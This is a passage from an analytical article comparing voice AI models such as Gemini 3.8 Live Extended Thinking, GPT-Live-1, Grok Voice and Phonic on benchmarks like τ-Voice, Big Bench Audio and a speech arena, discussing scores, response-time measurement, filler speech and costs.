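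- call the right function with the right amount

A mistake at any step leaves the database in the wrong state. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it resolves an *n*-step case with probability *p*ⁿ. At 90% per step, it would resolve about 35% of ten-step cases (0.9¹⁰).

Some steps in these cases must also be harder for the model than the Big Bench Audio puzzles, because the length of the cases can't fully explain the result. If the model handled every step as reliably as it answers those puzzles, at 97.7%, it would take 45 steps for its success rate to fall to 35%. Searching is probably one of the harder steps, because a model that finds the wrong document may reason correctly from the wrong rule. More thinking doesn't help much with that unless it leads the model to search again.

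Gemini 3.1 Flash Live shows a similar gap between two tests that involve tools. It scored 90.8% on ComplexFuncBench, as measured by Google, but resolved only 37.7% of τ-Voice cases. ComplexFuncBench sets the earlier part of each conversation in advance, so the model never has to recover from its own misunderstanding. In τ-Voice, mishearing an order number can cause errors throughout the rest of the call.

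Lack of time probably didn't cause the low banking score, since each call can last up to 40 minutes. Chance matters more, because Artificial Analysis bases its banking scores on a single attempt at each case. With 34 successes out of 97, the usual 95% interval runs from about 26% to 45%. Even at the top of that range, more than half of the customers would not get the right result.

### Conversations with real people

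In the Speech Agent Arena, where people vote after live calls, the order of Google's two models is reversed. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked the standard Gemini 3.8 Live second, with an Elo rating of 1,074, while Extended Thinking had 966. By the standard Elo formula, people would choose the cheaper standard model over Extended Thinking about 65% of the time.

A gap of 108 points is probably not due to chance. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, the 95% intervals for models with at least 650 conversations extended about 30 points or less on either side of the score. That table predates the 3.8 models, but their intervals should be similar once they have as many votes.

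The tasks are much easier than those in τ-Voice. In one, the participant orders two different pizzas and a side dish for less than $45 including delivery. In another, the participant asks about a swimming pool's Sunday hours and whether it provides towels. Both require little reasoning, so they barely test Extended Thinking's main strength.

The standard model also completed slightly more of the tasks that required a function call, at 93.2% against 89.1%. A task counts as a success only if the model makes the right final call with the right details, so adding a pizza the user didn't order is a failure. With a few hundred conversations per model, a four-point difference could be due to chance.

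The reason people like Extended Thinking so much less is not as clear. A longer silence before the first word can't be the main reason, because its response time on Big Bench Audio is only 0.17 seconds longer than the standard model's. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at the high level takes almost three seconds to respond on the same test, yet its rating was 1,062, nearly a hundred points above Extended Thinking's.

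One possible explanation is that Extended Thinking narrates even when it has nothing to work out. "Let me look into that" is reassuring before a difficult comparison of fares, but somewhat out of place before reading out the price of a swim. The voice or the length of the replies might also explain the votes. Participants answer diagnostic questions after their calls, and a breakdown of those answers would help to show which explanation is right, as would a test at the low thinking level.

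Artificial Analysis also tests conversational timing, using part of Full Duplex Bench to check whether a model waits when the user pauses, takes its turn when the user has finished, handles interruptions and keeps talking when the user says "mm-hmm". The standard model scored 96.1% and Extended Thinking 91.9%, compared with 74.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at the high level. Extended Thinking may have scored lower than the standard model partly because a model that talks while it thinks has more opportunities to speak at the wrong moment.

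### What goes into the index

The Speech to Speech Index is the plain average of four scores: Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice, task success in the Arena, and the Arena rating converted to a percentage. Artificial Analysis makes the conversion with the formula

Arena score = 100 / (1 + 10^((800 − Elo) / 400)).

SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) gives Extended Thinking an Elo rating of 990 in a comparison table, which converts to an expected 74.9% of votes against an opponent rated 800. The index is then (97.7 + 68.6 + 89.1 + 74.9) / 4 = 82.6.

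Artificial Analysis freezes the rating in this formula when a model qualifies for publication, so later votes don't change it. Extended Thinking's mid-November rating of 966 would give it an index of 81.9.

A small lead can also depend on what the index includes. It included Full Duplex Bench until August, and the original June version left out votes and task success. With the November scores, the June version would give Extended Thinking 86.1 and OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 86.5.

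The model's index of 82.6 is an average of four components, not a success rate. It combines a near-perfect score on puzzles with a score on customer-service cases, where the model failed almost one in three. Response time isn't one of the components, so a model that left callers in silence for ten seconds would lose points only if people voted against it.

### Measured response times

On Big Bench Audio, Artificial Analysis measured an average response time of 1.35 seconds for Extended Thinking at the high thinking level and 1.18 seconds for the standard model. In Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the high level took two seconds longer to respond than the minimal one. Google has almost eliminated the added delay from more thinking, at least as measured by the time to the first sound.

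*Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI* (Blake, 2026) describes response cycles under 500 milliseconds, but the measured averages are more than twice as long. The measured figures are a better basis for planning a phone service, and a slow connection adds further delay.

The first sound, at 1.35 seconds, may be only a filler, but the cost of running the test indirectly indicates how much work that time leaves out. Riley reports that a Big Bench Audio task cost about 2.5 cents on Grok Voice 3.0, and Artificial Analysis lists it at $4.80 per hour of input audio, so the average question must last about 19 seconds. At that length, a question costs about 1.8 cents on Extended Thinking, at the listed $3.50 an hour, and about 0.4 cents on the standard model, at $0.84 an hour.

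Google charges the same price per token for both models, so Extended Thinking must generate many more tokens. The difference of 1.4 cents would buy about 3,100 tokens at Google's price for text output, or about 1,200 at its price for audio. To generate even 1,200 tokens in 1.35 seconds, the model would have to produce almost 900 per second, several times the 200 used in earlier examples.

Extended Thinking probably doesn't do all that work before it speaks. It may do much of it after it starts speaking, as Google's description of background reasoning suggests. It may also start while the question is still playing, as the research model SHANKS does. Some of the extra tokens may be speech, possibly including an explanation after the answer, since 1,200 audio tokens are about 48 seconds of talking. The cost figures can't distinguish between these possibilities, but they make it very unlikely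 that 1.35 seconds covers all of the model's thinking.

Extended Thinking can cost more than four times as much as the standard model on hard questions, according to the same figures. In a long phone call, the repeated charge for earlier speech makes the relative difference in cost much smaller.

### Which tests notice a filler

The phone-plan call shows how much the choice of measurement matters. The table compares the call's invented timings with those of a model that thinks in silence. Both models take 2.8 seconds to say the answer.

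| Seconds after the caller stops | Silent model | Talking model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sound | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| End of the first complete sentence | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| Start of the answer | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| End of the reply | 8.8 | 9.0 |

The talking model makes its first sound five seconds sooner but starts its answer 0.2 seconds later. Artificial Analysis measures the delay to the first sound.

LiveKit's *Benchmarks* partly addresses this by recording the time to the first token, the time to the first complete sentence and the total response time. LiveKit considers the time to the first sentence the most important for voice, because an agent can start talking at that point, and it warns that a model can produce a short fragment long before then. This measure includes the delay when a model starts with "Well," and then pauses to reason, but misses a delay that follows a complete sentence such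 as "Let me add those up".

The total response time includes both the wait for the answer and everything the model says afterwards, so a model that answers immediately and then explains the answer for 20 seconds looks slower than one that stalls for ten seconds and then says "plan A".

Fillers mostly don't affect accuracy scores. In May, Artificial Analysis updated the judge for Big Bench Audio to more reliably recognize the correct final answer in a long reply, even one that discusses wrong alternatives first. This is fair to models that reason aloud, but it also means a model can talk for half a minute before answering without lowering its score. A τ-Voice score likewise depends on the database, not on how long the customer waited.

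Full Duplex Bench checks whether a model responds promptly at the end of a turn, but a good score doesn't show how promptly it responds to a hard question. StepFun's StepAudio 3 Realtime leads the version that Artificial Analysis uses, with 98.9%, but takes an average of 8.83 seconds to make a sound on Big Bench Audio. It presumably replies quickly to the ordinary remarks in Full Duplex Bench and thinks for a long time about the puzzles in Big Bench Audio.

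People in the Arena can vote against a slow answer, but they rarely ask questions that require long thought. None of these tests fully covers the situation Google built Extended Thinking for, in which a person asks a difficult question and waits on the line for the answer.

A developer can measure the time to answer with fairly simple equipment. A test program plays a recorded question and records the reply, and a speech recognizer marks when each word begins. A person or a judge model then finds the first word of the correct answer, where the timing ends. A guess that the model later takes back shouldn't count as the answer, because counting it would reward guessing.

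Developers should run the same questions at all three thinking levels and on the standard model. OpenAI recommends evaluating GPT-Live first with synthetic audio and a single request, then with recordings of real speech. That order makes it easier to tell whether a late answer comes from long thinking or from trouble understanding the caller.

### Rivals at launch

Extended Thinking's closest rivals in September were OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 and SpaceXSI's Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, which is called Grok Voice 2.0 on later leaderboards. The table gives Artificial Analysis' figures from mid-November, when all these models were still on its list.

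| | Extended Thinking (high) | Gemini 3.8 Live | GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | Grok Voice 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech to Speech Index | 82.6 | 74.5 | 83.2 | 81.3 |
| Big Bench Audio | 97.7% | 91.7% | 90.1% | 97.2% |
| τ-Voice | 68.6% | 30.1% | 74.5% | 56.5% |
| Arena task success | 89.1% | 93.2% | 87.4% | 94.6% |
| Arena Elo rating | 966 | 1,074 | 1,027 | 991 |
| Full Duplex Bench | 91.9% | 96.1% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
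| Response time | 1.35 s | 1.18 s | 1.34 s | 0.70 s |

OpenAI discloses that GPT-Live-1 uses two models. One talks to the user and hands difficult requests to a text model, in this case GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tells developers to judge the two together, because the speaking model has to pass on what the user wants and the text model has to return a verified result.

That division may explain GPT-Live-1's uneven scores. It was ahead on τ-Voice but got 99 of the 1,000 logic puzzles wrong, compared with 23 for Extended Thinking. GPT-6 Astra should solve such puzzles easily, so the speaking model may have answered some of them itself or left out a detail when passing them on. Developers take the same risk when they connect the standard Gemini 3.8 Live to a text model.

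GPT-Live-1's six-point lead over Extended Thinking on τ-Voice is also uncertain. Artificial Analysis noted that GPT-Live-1's score of 74.5% came from a single trial, whereas it normally averages three. With 278 cases, that score has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

Scores on the newer τ-Voice 2.0 are also harder to compare, because Artificial Analysis gives GPT-Live-1 extra instructions to pass reasoning and tool calls to its text model, following Sierra's defaults, and changes how the simulated caller works. Every other model gets only the shared instructions. A system made of two models may need the extra instructions, but a developer who leaves them out could get worse results than the score suggests.

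Grok Voice 2.0 responded in about half the time of Extended Thinking and did nearly as well on the puzzles, but scored 12 points lower on τ-Voice. It might still be the better choice for a company whose callers mostly want to book or order something, since it was faster and completed more of the Arena's tasks.

### Standings since the launch

Extended Thinking held first place for less than a month. Blake gives GPT-Live-1 an index of 81.5 at the time of Google's launch, 1.1 points behind Extended Thinking. By 14 October, when SpaceXSI released Grok Voice 3.0, Riley reported 83.2 for the OpenAI model and 86.9 for the new Grok. It is unclear why the OpenAI model's score rose. Riley also attributes the score of 82.6 to "Gemini 3.8 Live", but it belongs to Extended Thinking.

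In late November, Artificial Analysis ranked Extended Thinking fifth and the standard model ninth. Two models from the voice company Phonic were at the top.

| Place | Model | Index | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice | Response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Phonic 1.1 (high) | 89.1 | 99.5% | 82.8% | 0.80 s |
| 2 | Phonic 1 (high) | 87.1 | 98.9% | 79.9% | 0.61 s |
| 3 | Grok Voice 3.0 | 86.9 | 98.5% | 71.6% | 0.81 s |
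| 4 | GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 83.2 | 90.1% | 74.5% | 1.34 s |
| 5 | Extended Thinking (high) | 82.6 | 97.7% | 68.6% | 1.35 s |
| 9 | Gemini 3.8 Live | 74.5 | 91.7% | 30.1% | 1.18 s |

Phonic 1.1 makes its first sound more than half a second earlier than Extended Thinking and resolves 14 more of every 100 customer-service cases. Extended Thinking remains the cheapest of the top five to run on Big Bench Audio.
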